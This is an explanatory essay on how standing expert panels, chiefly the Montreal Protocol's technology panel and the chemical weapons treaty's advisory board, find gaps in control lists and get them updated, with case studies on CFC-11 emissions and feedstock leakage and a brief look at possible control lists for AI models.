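# Standing expert panels as the trigger for updating control lists: ozone, chemical weapons and AI

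## What control lists miss and what standing panels do about it

Governments that want to restrict a dangerous technology usually write a control list, which names the substances, items, uses or thresholds to which a treaty's or law's restrictions apply. A list might cover gases that damage the ozone layer, ingredients of nerve agents or, in principle, certain kinds of AI model. Lists go out of date, so some treaties keep a standing panel, a permanent body of experts that reports to those who can change the list. The treaties on ozone and chemical weapons have had such panels for decades. Expert bodies on AI are much younger, and it is an open question whether any of them could help keep a control list current without falling under the influence of the companies whose products are on it.

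Regulators like lists because people can apply them without being experts. A factory manager and an inspector can look up the same entry to see whether a chemical is covered, and neither has to judge how dangerous it is. A general standard such as "make nothing that seriously harms the ozone layer" covers everything in principle, but each firm has to decide for itself whether it is in breach, and the authorities have to prove a firm wrong. A list is clearer, but anything its drafters left off stays unrestricted by default. A gap is something that causes the harm a control list is meant to prevent but falls outside the list or the rules.

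### Two treaties and their lists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting the production and consumption of the gases that destroy it. It has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. The original text of the *Montreal Protocol* defines a "controlled substance" as one listed in its Annex A, and later changes added further annexes. A company that makes an ozone-destroying gas therefore breaks no control under the Protocol if the gas is not listed in an annex.

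The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The OPCW had 193 member states when its annual conference opened in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Convention has three lists, called Schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in large commercial quantities. Phosgene, a choking agent that is also a raw material for plastics, is in Schedule 3.

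The large difference from the ozone treaty is that the Schedules, in the annex's own words, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The definition is in Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full. It treats every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is anything that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on life processes. The drafters listed the permitted purposes (industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; law enforcement) and banned the rest. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, though "general ban" is a plainer name.

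Chlorine, the standard example, is in none of the Schedules and has many ordinary uses. Yet anyone who releases it as a method of warfare, or to hurt someone, has used a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The same article notes that the general ban is meant to cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet.

A more contested case arose in February 2026. In a *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), five governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in prison in 2024. Schedule 1 names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Russia called the allegation absurd and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Whether Russia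 poisoned Navalny is a question of evidence, and the statement contains no laboratory data. Russia's legal argument looks weak, though. Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and the legal scholar Barry de Vries concludes in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that epibatidine qualifies.

De Vries also points out that routine declarations and inspections don't cover the many toxins left out of the Schedules. Killing someone with epibatidine violates the Convention, but inspectors have no routine reason to look for it beforehand. The contents of the Schedules therefore still matter, even though the general ban covers unlisted toxins.

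### Four ways a gap opens

The simplest case is a new substance. In 2018 an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Agents of that family entered Schedule 1 only in June 2020, as Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) records. (They were new to the list rather than new to the world: Soviet chemists had developed them decades earlier.)

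Someone can also alter a listed substance slightly or switch to a close relative. The Kigali Amendment lists its 18 HFCs individually, so any other HFC is uncontrolled, however similar it is to a listed one. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the Protocol's parties, covers these unlisted HFCs in its reports.

The drafters of the Schedules guarded against this by listing whole families of chemicals. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains the method for diplomats. The entry that covers the nerve agent sarin fixes a core structure and lets two attached groups vary. One group may have up to ten carbon atoms, and the other must be one of four small groups. This single entry covers a great many molecules, but it leaves out a chemical that falls just outside the definition, even if that chemical is about as toxic. Wider entries in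 Schedule 2 cover some of these excluded chemicals, and the guide describes no case of anyone exploiting the gap. The Convention's drafters evidently had the problem in mind, since a close structural resemblance to a Schedule 1 chemical is one of the grounds for adding a chemical to Schedule 1.

Exemptions are a messier source of gaps, because the substance is listed but still used. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that destroys ozone. According to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), the parties have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of it over 30 years. But the Protocol exempts quarantine treatment against specific pests and "pre-shipment" treatment of goods before export. Reported consumption for these exempt uses was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, and the concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling. TEAP says many parties are still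 confused about which treatments count as quarantine and which as pre-shipment.

The distinction matters because TEAP estimates that pre-shipment accounts for roughly 35 per cent of exempt use, and alternatives exist for most of it. If that share held in 2024, pre-shipment use was about 2,800 tonnes that year. TEAP also cites surveys that found methyl bromide in sectors with neither an approval nor an exemption. This is closer to outright violation than to stretching the exemption, but both weaken the phase-out. The panel addresses both by advising the parties to consider limiting the exemption to quarantine.

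A state can avoid a threshold by staying just below it. States must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, but Article II excludes any plant with the capacity to make less than one tonne of the chemical in question a year, so a plant designed to make 900 kilograms falls outside the definition. Because the limit applies to capacity rather than actual output, running a large plant slowly does not exempt it. The rule would be harder to apply to several small plants that are each below the limit. This is an inference from the text, not a known case of evasion, and the general ban would still cover anything the plants made for use as a weapon.

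These gaps call for different kinds of monitoring. A chemist may well spot a new molecule by reading the literature, but the literature won't show that an exemption is being used more broadly than intended. Evidence of that turns up in trade figures, surveys of users, or a mismatch between what governments report and what instruments measure in the air.

### From noticing a gap to changing the rule

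Closing a gap takes four steps, and different people usually carry them out.

1. Detect: somebody notices that a harmful thing is escaping the controls.
2. Assess: experts establish how much harm it does, how widespread it is and, often, what could replace it.
3. Transmit: the finding reaches the people who can change the list, in a form they can act on.
4. Decide: those people change the list or the rules around it, or decline to.

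Standing panels work mainly between detection and the decision to update a list. They can also help with detection, though their instructions may limit what they look for. According to the Ozone Secretariat's summary, a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties has TEAP review "possible new substances" only if specific conditions are met. The same restriction applies to n-propyl bromide, an ozone-depleting solvent that the Protocol does not control.

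Two items from the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, summarised by the Ozone Secretariat, show how differently the last step can go. One concerned HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas already on the list. TEAP and the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel told the parties that the amounts governments report do not match the amounts observed in the atmosphere. The parties then adopted a decision that encouraged governments to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. All four steps, from detection to decision, took place, but the controls on HFC-23 did not change.

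The other item was steam plasma arc, a technique for destroying unwanted gases. Canada had submitted it for approval. TEAP found that it destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of each of the four gases for which Canada had supplied data. In May it recommended that the parties add the technique to their list of approved methods, and they did so in November. This was an easy case because the test was clear and numerical and apparently nobody's production was at stake. The HFC-23 discrepancy is harder because its cause is still uncertain and an answer might embarrass somebody. A slow decision is therefore weak evidence that the experts failed, since even a good assessment does not guarantee a decision.

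How much a panel's finding can achieve also depends on its legal effect. A finding may or may not be a trigger, meaning an act that obliges or permits decision-makers to consider a change.

The weakest panels only inform, such as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), 25 experts who advise the organisation's Director-General. The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) let the board report on developments in science, but its role in changes to the Schedules is to advise on proposals "originated by States Parties". Even a well-founded concern from the board leads to no change unless a government proposes one.

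A panel has more power if it can start a procedure itself. Decision-makers can still choose the outcome, but they no longer have sole control over whether the question comes up. The European Union's scientific panel on AI has a similar power, since it may send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model.

A panel has even more power when its findings limit what decision-makers may do. A treaty might let governments accept or reject a recommendation but not rewrite it, or it might have the panel settle the scientific questions before anyone votes. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances partly does this. The World Health Organization's assessments are decisive on medical and scientific matters, while governments weigh the other considerations and vote.

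A stronger trigger makes a panel's findings harder to ignore, including mistaken ones. It also gives governments more reason to fight over who sits on the panel, and companies more reason to care what it concludes.

### What a control list for AI could contain

Banned uses would be the easiest entries to write. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated settings. Everyone can understand such a ban, but it covers how people use a system and does little about a model that many people could use to cause harm at the same time.

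Listing dangerous capabilities would come closer to the real worry. An entry might cover any model that can guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon, or that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Such entries would be harder to verify than chemical ones. A laboratory can identify sarin in a sample with great confidence, but a test of an AI model shows only what the model did under the test conditions, and the same model may do more with better instructions or extra software tools.

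Computing thresholds avoid that difficulty by counting the calculations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. Like a good chemical list, such a threshold is clear enough for a developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to tell whether its model exceeds it. But computation is only a stand-in for danger, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve.

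Every kind of gap in the chemical lists has a plausible counterpart in AI control lists. A model might acquire a harmful capability that no one thought to list. A developer might train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. A research exemption might end up covering a commercial product, and a developer might stop a training run just short of the threshold.

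A general ban could cover only part of what an AI control list leaves out. The general ban on chemical weapons depends on what the holder of a chemical intends. That approach suits a person who sets out to do harm with an AI model, but it works much less well for a developer who means no harm and releases a model that other people misuse or that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee. In this respect AI is more like refrigerants than nerve gas, because the firms that made refrigerants were not trying to thin the ozone layer. Rules against unintended harm have to specify in advance what is restricted, so they depend heavily on someone keeping the specification up to date.

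Whoever does that job for AI will need information and expertise that developers hold, which creates a risk of capture. A public body is captured when its work is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to help regulate. A panel can drift that way without bribery if it relies on the regulated companies for its members, data or money. Some reliance is hard to avoid. The SAB's terms of reference allow members to come from chemical companies, which hold much of the relevant knowledge. With AI, the risk of capture begins at detection, since a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it.

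## How the ozone treaty's technology panel finds gaps

Ozone-destroying gases that leak from the factories that make them spread through the lower atmosphere within a year or two, and anyone with a sensitive enough instrument can measure them there. TEAP has no instruments of its own. Its members are volunteers who read reports, gather industry figures and model where the gases go. Atmospheric scientists discovered the surge in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, that led to the panel's best-known recent investigation.

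### The panel and its committees

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. According to UNEP's *Assessment Panels*, the UN Environment Programme started the process in 1988, and the parties approved four panels at their first meeting in 1989. The technology and economics panels soon merged to form TEAP. The other two continue as the Scientific Assessment Panel, which tracks the atmosphere, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which studies how ozone loss affects people and ecosystems. The parties must therefore review their controls on schedule, even if nobody has complained, but Article 6 doesn't require them to change anything.

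The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012, sets the rules for TEAP. The panel should have about 18 to 22 members, including two or three co-chairs, and about half the members should come from developing countries. In May 2026 it had 21 members, ten of them from countries that the Protocol treats as developing, which include China and Brazil. The three co-chairs came from the United States, Colombia and Britain.

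Governments nominate the panel's members, and the annual Meeting of the Parties appoints them for renewable terms of up to four years. Current government representatives may not serve. Members may work in industry, subject to disclosure rules, but they serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or the government that nominated them.

Technical options committees, one level below TEAP, do most of the detailed work. Each covers a sector, such as foams or refrigeration, and has about 20 experts led by two co-chairs. The co-chairs also sit on TEAP and choose the committee's other members in consultation with it. When a question fits no committee or spans several, TEAP can set up a temporary task force without waiting for the parties to meet. A task force normally lasts no more than a year and needs the parties' approval to last longer.

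All these bodies write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. They meet without observers, although anyone may send them information. TEAP can attach comments to a committee's final report but can make only the corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept, so governments read even unwelcome findings in the committee's own words.

TEAP presents information and recommendations "when specifically requested", but two old decisions give it a standing request for updates on every sector. In practice, it uses these updates to raise what it thinks governments should know. Without the standing request, a strict reading of the rule would stop it from raising any problem that no government had thought of. TEAP also may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans, and it words its advice cautiously, typically as something that parties "may wish to consider".

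TEAP's warnings about PFAS, a large family of very long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, show that the panel has room to raise issues that go beyond ozone. It has discussed PFAS in its reports since 2022. Several governments want to restrict these chemicals for reasons unrelated to ozone, but many are also gases that the Protocol controls. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, experts told the parties in November 2025 that nearly a third of the controlled gases can count as PFAS.

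In May 2026 TEAP gave an example. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that destroys ozone, and the European Union's draft restrictions on PFAS would ban important substitutes for it. An EU committee's draft opinion recommended a 12-year grace period for one substitute in hand-held extinguishers, but nobody had proposed one for the blend that might replace halon in cargo compartments. The PFAS restrictions could therefore prevent aircraft makers from replacing halon. Finding this problem took people who know what aircraft makers can use, because measurements of the air would not have revealed it.

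### What goes in and what comes out

TEAP times its work around the parties' meetings. In 2026 it met in Brussels in April and in May published its progress report and an estimate of the money developing countries would need to comply. Governments discussed the material at a working group in July. TEAP then scheduled two more volumes for September, including a response to the parties' questions about HFC-23, before the parties met in November to take decisions. A fuller assessment comes every four years, on the Article 6 timetable.

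The May progress report gives an idea of what the five committees look for:

| Committee | One of its findings in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fire suppression | Stocks of halon 1301 will run out around 2035, give or take four years |
| Foams | China gave no production quota for HCFC-141b, an ozone-depleting gas used to make foam, so supply will cease |
| Methyl bromide | Publications from China point to unexplained emissions of about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year |
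| Medical and chemicals | Companies used about 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances as chemical raw material in 2024 |
| Refrigeration | Better handling of refrigerants over their lifetime could halve projected emissions in 2050 |

Some of these findings rest on figures that governments must report each year under the Protocol, and others on data from industries and international bodies. To estimate when halon will run out, the fire suppression committee worked with the UN's civil aviation agency and combined data on aviation, oil and gas, nuclear power plants and shipbreaking. Firms also supply information through their governments. Canada's request for approval of the steam plasma technique included confidential data, and the committee asked Canada follow-up questions about it.

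With figures like these, a committee can build a "bottom-up" estimate of emissions from the amount of a gas that companies made, what they used it for, and how fast it leaks from each use. Atmospheric scientists make a "top-down" estimate by measuring how much of the gas is in the air and calculating how much must have escaped. Neither method is reliable alone, but their errors have different causes, so a disagreement between them is informative.

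The two agree well for halon 1301 in data up to 2024, which is good evidence that no large source has been missed. They don't agree for methyl bromide, where the unexplained emissions in the table equal between half and slightly more than all of the consumption reported worldwide for exempt uses. Reporting errors may partly explain the gap, since TEAP has had trouble understanding some governments' reports and has had to ask about possible mistakes.

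### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Manufacturers of insulating foam once routinely used CFC-11 as a blowing agent, the gas that makes the bubbles in the plastic, and it stays in those bubbles for decades. The parties agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. CFC-11 was therefore already on the control list and banned, but the rules might fail to catch someone who kept making it.

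Scientists can estimate emissions of such a gas by a kind of bookkeeping. Let $B$ be the mass of the gas in the atmosphere, $E$ the amount emitted per year and $\tau$ the average time that a molecule survives. Then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}.$$

For CFC-11, $\tau$ is about 50 years, so natural processes remove about 2 per cent of the gas annually, as Associated Press (2018) reported. In round numbers of roughly the right size, an atmosphere holding 5 million tonnes would lose 100,000 tonnes a year. If measurements show that the total fell by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have added 60,000 tonnes that year.

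Some emissions were expected, because old foam and equipment still held a large store of CFC-11, which experts call a "bank", and leaked it slowly. Emissions from a bank should shrink as it empties, and the concentration in the air should keep falling at a steady or increasing percentage rate.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used measurements from remote sites, far from any factory. They found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. Using a simple model like the one above, they estimated that annual emissions after 2012 were 13,000 tonnes higher than before, plus or minus 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Their co-author Matt Rigby, in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, rounded the figure to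 about 10,000 tonnes and reported that later data supported the finding.

The weak point of the calculation is the loss term, $B/\tau$. Sunlight breaks up CFC-11 high in the stratosphere, and air that has lost its CFC-11 there later sinks back down. If the circulation changed so that less of that air returned, the concentration near the ground would fall more slowly even with no new emissions. The team tested this with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and still found an increase in emissions, but it might have been up to 50 per cent smaller than the simple model gave.

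Two further observations strongly suggested new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a new northern source would have this effect. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals, as if they were arriving in the same polluted air. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the increase seemed unrelated to past production, which suggested that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

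People disagreed about how much the extra emissions mattered. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who had not worked on the paper, told Associated Press that this was "rogue production" and would threaten the ozone layer's recovery if it continued. EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon producers, replied that the emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery even if they continued at that level. That argument depends on emissions staying level, but illegal production could have grown, and any CFC-11 that went into foam would leak for decades after production stopped.

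### Finding the source

The parties took up the problem in November 2018, six months after the paper appeared. In Decision XXX/3 they asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to report on the increase, and TEAP to identify what kinds of production, use or leakage from banks could have caused emissions of this size. They also asked governments for any information that might help. TEAP set up a task force, which delivered a preliminary report and then a final one in 2019.

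Meanwhile, atmospheric scientists narrowed down the source of the emissions. Rigby and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in May 2019, used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration at such a station jumps whenever the wind has passed over a source. The team modelled where each parcel of air had come from, and so could work out which regions were responsible for the emissions and how large they were.

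The team found that emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team saw no significant increase anywhere else they could check, but large parts of the world had no station nearby taking frequent measurements, so the origin of the rest of the rise remained unknown.

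The stations could show where the gas came from but not how it was being used. TEAP's task force drew on its knowledge of the industry to compare the measured rise with the emissions that each possible source could plausibly generate. The sources included old foam, refrigeration equipment, other chemical processes and new production. Leaks from existing banks could not account for such a large, sudden increase. The best explanation was new production of CFC-11 for insulating foam.

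That answer made the problem look bigger. Foam releases only part of its blowing agent during manufacture and keeps the rest, so anyone making foam has to use much more CFC-11 than escapes in the same year. The task force estimated that production must have been in the tens of thousands of tonnes a year. It also looked at motive. The Protocol was by then restricting HCFC-141b, the usual replacement for CFC-11 in foam in developing countries, and as the replacement became scarcer and dearer the old gas became more attractive. A control on one listed substance can therefore encourage cheating on another. (If that account is right, the end of HCFC-141b production in China in 2026 is a good moment to watch CFC-11 closely, though companies now have more alternatives than they had in 2013.)

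In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11. This didn't establish the total, but it pointed to foam more than a year before the task force finished.

A 2021 follow-up paper led by Montzka found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level. A companion paper found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their pre-2013 level. Much of the illegal production probably stopped once it came under international scrutiny, although air samples can't show why a factory closed. The foam already made still holds a bank of the gas, and the follow-up paper estimated that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to it. The range is wide because nobody knows how much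 the illegal plants made.

Monitoring stations found the anomaly, other stations located a large part of it, and TEAP helped to explain it. The panel itself could hardly have detected the new production, because it gets its production figures from governments and none had reported it. The two groups of experts overlap, as Lambert Kuijpers, a former co-chair of TEAP, co-wrote the 2018 paper. But the evidence that started the investigation came from instruments that no producer controlled and that scientists had been running for decades for general purposes.

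Even this independent signal was slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but the rise became publicly known only in 2018, partly because scientists needed several years of data to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Coverage was also patchy, as Rigby's team had found, and it still is. *Expanding the Watch*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), describes how WMO coordinates long-term monitoring through its Global Atmosphere Watch programme. Many regions, particularly in the global South, still have few stations.

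The parties discussed new stations in November 2026, including who would pay for them, who could see the data and who would be liable. They agreed that the subject was important but could not agree on how the arrangements would work for potential host countries, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted no decision. A government may reasonably hesitate to host an instrument that could implicate its own industry or a neighbour's.

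### The feedstock exemption

Some legal production also escapes the Protocol's controls. When the parties calculate a country's "production" of a controlled substance, they subtract any amount that companies use entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for making another chemical. HCFC-22, for example, is an ozone-depleting refrigerant that is also used to make the non-stick plastic PTFE. Making the plastic destroys the HCFC-22, so the drafters saw little reason to restrict this use.

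According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, the parties exempted feedstock because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of it would escape and that production for feedstock use would decline. In 1990 the parties urged governments to keep feedstock emissions low, and governments have to report the quantities, but no limit applies.

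Both expectations proved wrong. Reported use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Reimann and colleagues, quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The leak rate is also far higher than assumed. The team projects that, if nothing changes, feedstock-related emissions will equal 3.6 per cent of production from 2024 to 2100, about seven times the old estimate, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

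According to TEAP, governments reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for feedstock in 2024, slightly less than the year before. Just over half was HCFC-22. A leak rate of 0.5 per cent would mean emissions of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, and a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about 70,000. These estimates are only a rough illustration, since leak rates differ between chemicals and a tonne of HCFC-22 does far less damage to ozone than a tonne of CFC-11. Still, the larger figure is several times the 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that caused alarm in 2018, and emissions on that scale would not break the treaty's rules.

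Reimann and colleagues estimate that these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer in the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven, to around 2073. Down To Earth sets that date beside a World Meteorological Organization forecast of recovery by about 2040 outside the polar regions. The two dates are 33 years apart rather than seven, so they evidently measure recovery in different ways, and the seven-year delay is the meaningful figure. That estimate depends on a projection of chemical production through 2100, and production is much harder to forecast than emissions are to measure.

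The detection again came largely from outside TEAP's ordinary reporting. Governments had reported the growing quantities every year, and TEAP had published them, but measurements of the air revealed leakage that nobody had reported accurately. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the Scientific Assessment Panel had already flagged the problem in its 2022 assessment, which showed larger emissions than expected of HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs that industry still uses as feedstock.

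The exemption has not changed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that government negotiators discussed feedstock in a separate group at the parties' meeting in November 2025 but could not agree. The campaign group EIA, which had investigated the Chinese foam companies, argues in *New scientific study shows it's time to close the Montreal Protocol's feedstock loophole* that the new findings leave the parties no excuse for waiting.

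Abolishing the exemption would be drastic, because it would cut off the raw material for plastics and for some of the refrigerants that replace HFCs. Limiting how much a plant may leak seems more practical, but it would require data on how much each plant or process emits, which the present reports don't provide. TEAP's medical and chemicals committee would be the natural place to start, because it already collects information on good practice in controlling these emissions.

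Feedstock use is also a growing climate concern. Production of HFCs for feedstock, which has its own exemption, rose about 15 per cent, from 183,539 tonnes in 2023 to 211,326 in 2024. Factories that make HCFC-22 also generate HFC-23 as a by-product, so the more HCFC-22 the plastics industry needs, the more HFC-23 must be captured and destroyed.

### The 2026 assessments

The next scheduled chance to consider all this is the 2026 round of assessments under Article 6. TEAP has named PFAS as a focus of the panels' reports. The Scientific Assessment Panel's volume has a chapter on ozone-depleting substances and other gases of interest to the Protocol. NOAA, the US agency whose scientists led the CFC-11 discovery, reports in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) that the panel has published the executive summary and that the full report is due at the end of 2026.

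The four-yearly assessments take a long time to assemble. NOAA's published timetable scheduled second drafts for January 2026 and outside review from late April, and journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June. The feedstock paper appeared in April and so met the deadline. A discovery made in July would have missed it and might have waited four years for the next assessment, unless the parties asked for a special report as they did over CFC-11. The assessments are thorough, but for anything urgent the parties depend on the annual reports and on requesting special ones.

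In November 2026 the parties agreed to cut back part of that annual reporting to save time and money. The committees on methyl bromide and foams need report only every two years, unless the parties have specific needs, and some in-person technical meetings will become less frequent. The parties also restructured the medical and chemicals committee, which handles feedstock. There is a fair case for fewer reports now that less is left to phase out, but the methyl bromide committee has just drawn attention to several thousand tonnes of unexplained emissions a year, and the illegal CFC-11 went into foam.

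## How ozone findings become binding rules

A TEAP report changes a rule only if a government turns its finding into a proposal and other governments accept it. The approval of steam plasma arc, the gas-destruction technique Canada submitted, is a good example of the ordinary process because nobody opposed it.

### From TEAP's report to a decision

The approval mattered in practice because the Protocol lets a country subtract whatever it destroys with an approved technique from its "production". In July 2026 TEAP's chemicals committee presented its favourable evaluation to the Open-ended Working Group, a mid-year meeting of the parties that prepares decisions but can't adopt them.

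The evaluation contained nothing for delegates to adopt. On Monday Canada asked for an agenda item, and on Wednesday it presented a draft decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The United States asked how well the process worked and whether anyone was using it, and Bahrain worried about the cost for developing countries. The group then forwarded Canada's draft to the Meeting of the Parties.

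The text appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026). It cites TEAP's recommendation and approves the technique for the main CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, but leaves its status for halons and methyl bromide undetermined. The parties' approval came six months after TEAP's report.

In such negotiations, TEAP answers questions and does more calculations if the parties ask. In July it told the European Union that it is always "policy neutral". That position is hard to maintain, since at the same meeting TEAP called for closer alignment between jurisdictions' rules on PFAS.

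Governments are also willing to disregard TEAP's numbers. They asked it how much developing countries would need in 2027–2029 from the Multilateral Fund, which helps those countries comply. TEAP's latest estimate was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the parties settled on $695 million, a little more than half of the lower figure.

Donor countries had complained in July that TEAP based its cost estimates on the consumption the treaty allows rather than what countries actually consume. They had some reason to be sceptical, as $335 million of the agreed sum is carried over from earlier funding. But slow spending doesn't prove the needs were small, and several developing countries said TEAP had left out real costs.

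### Adjusting controls on a listed substance

The parties cannot change the Protocol's controls through an ordinary decision. For substances already on the list, they can use a fast procedure under Article 2(9) called an adjustment. An adjustment can change how much of a substance countries may produce or consume, and by when. It can also revise a substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11.

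The rules, in the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, are as follows:

1. The Secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Those votes must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
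4. The Depositary, the UN office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date, and it binds every party.

The double majority prevents developing countries and other parties from imposing controls on each other. If 140 developing countries and 50 others vote, the developing countries could reach the two-thirds threshold of 127 votes by themselves, but they would still need 26 of the 50 others. The original 1987 rule instead required the supporters of an adjustment to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of controlled substances, which favoured big consumers.

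The parties have never used the voting rule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that when a dispute over committee seats looked as if it might go to a vote in July 2026, the head of the Secretariat said this would be the first vote under the Protocol. In practice, a determined minority can therefore hold up an adjustment even though the other parties could outvote it.

Unusually, an adjustment binds governments without their ratifying it, because they accepted the procedure when they joined the Protocol. A government that objects to an adjustment would have to leave the Protocol to avoid it.

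With the standard delay, a proposal takes at least 12 months to become a binding rule. That includes six months' notice before adoption and six months after notification, assuming that the Depositary notifies everyone on the day of adoption. The parties could shorten the second period by saying so in their decision, but under Article 2(9) they can't shorten the first. In 1990 they adopted a set of adjustments on 29 June that took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding the six months' notice to that delay of just over eight months gives a more realistic total of about 14 months.

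The deadline for proposals can add another year. The 2026 Meeting of the Parties opened on 2 November, so the Secretariat had to circulate any proposed adjustment by 2 May. TEAP's progress report came out in May, so a government that first learned of a problem from it had almost certainly missed the deadline and would have to wait for the 2027 meeting. The new rule would then take effect around the middle of 2028, two years after TEAP's finding.

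### Adding a substance to the list

Under Article 2(10), the parties may add substances to the list or remove them, and decide what controls apply, but only through the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty under which they negotiated the Protocol. This procedure also requires six months' notice and an effort to reach consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Governments must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only those that do.

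The 1987 version of Article 2(10), which the Ozone Secretariat still has online, also included a sentence making such a decision effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment of 1990 deleted that sentence.

The waiting times after adoption show what ratification costs:

| Change | Route | Adopted | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster phase-out of the original CFCs and halons | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months |
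| More CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 months |
| Faster phase-out of HCFCs | Adjustment | September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 months |
| HFCs | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 months |

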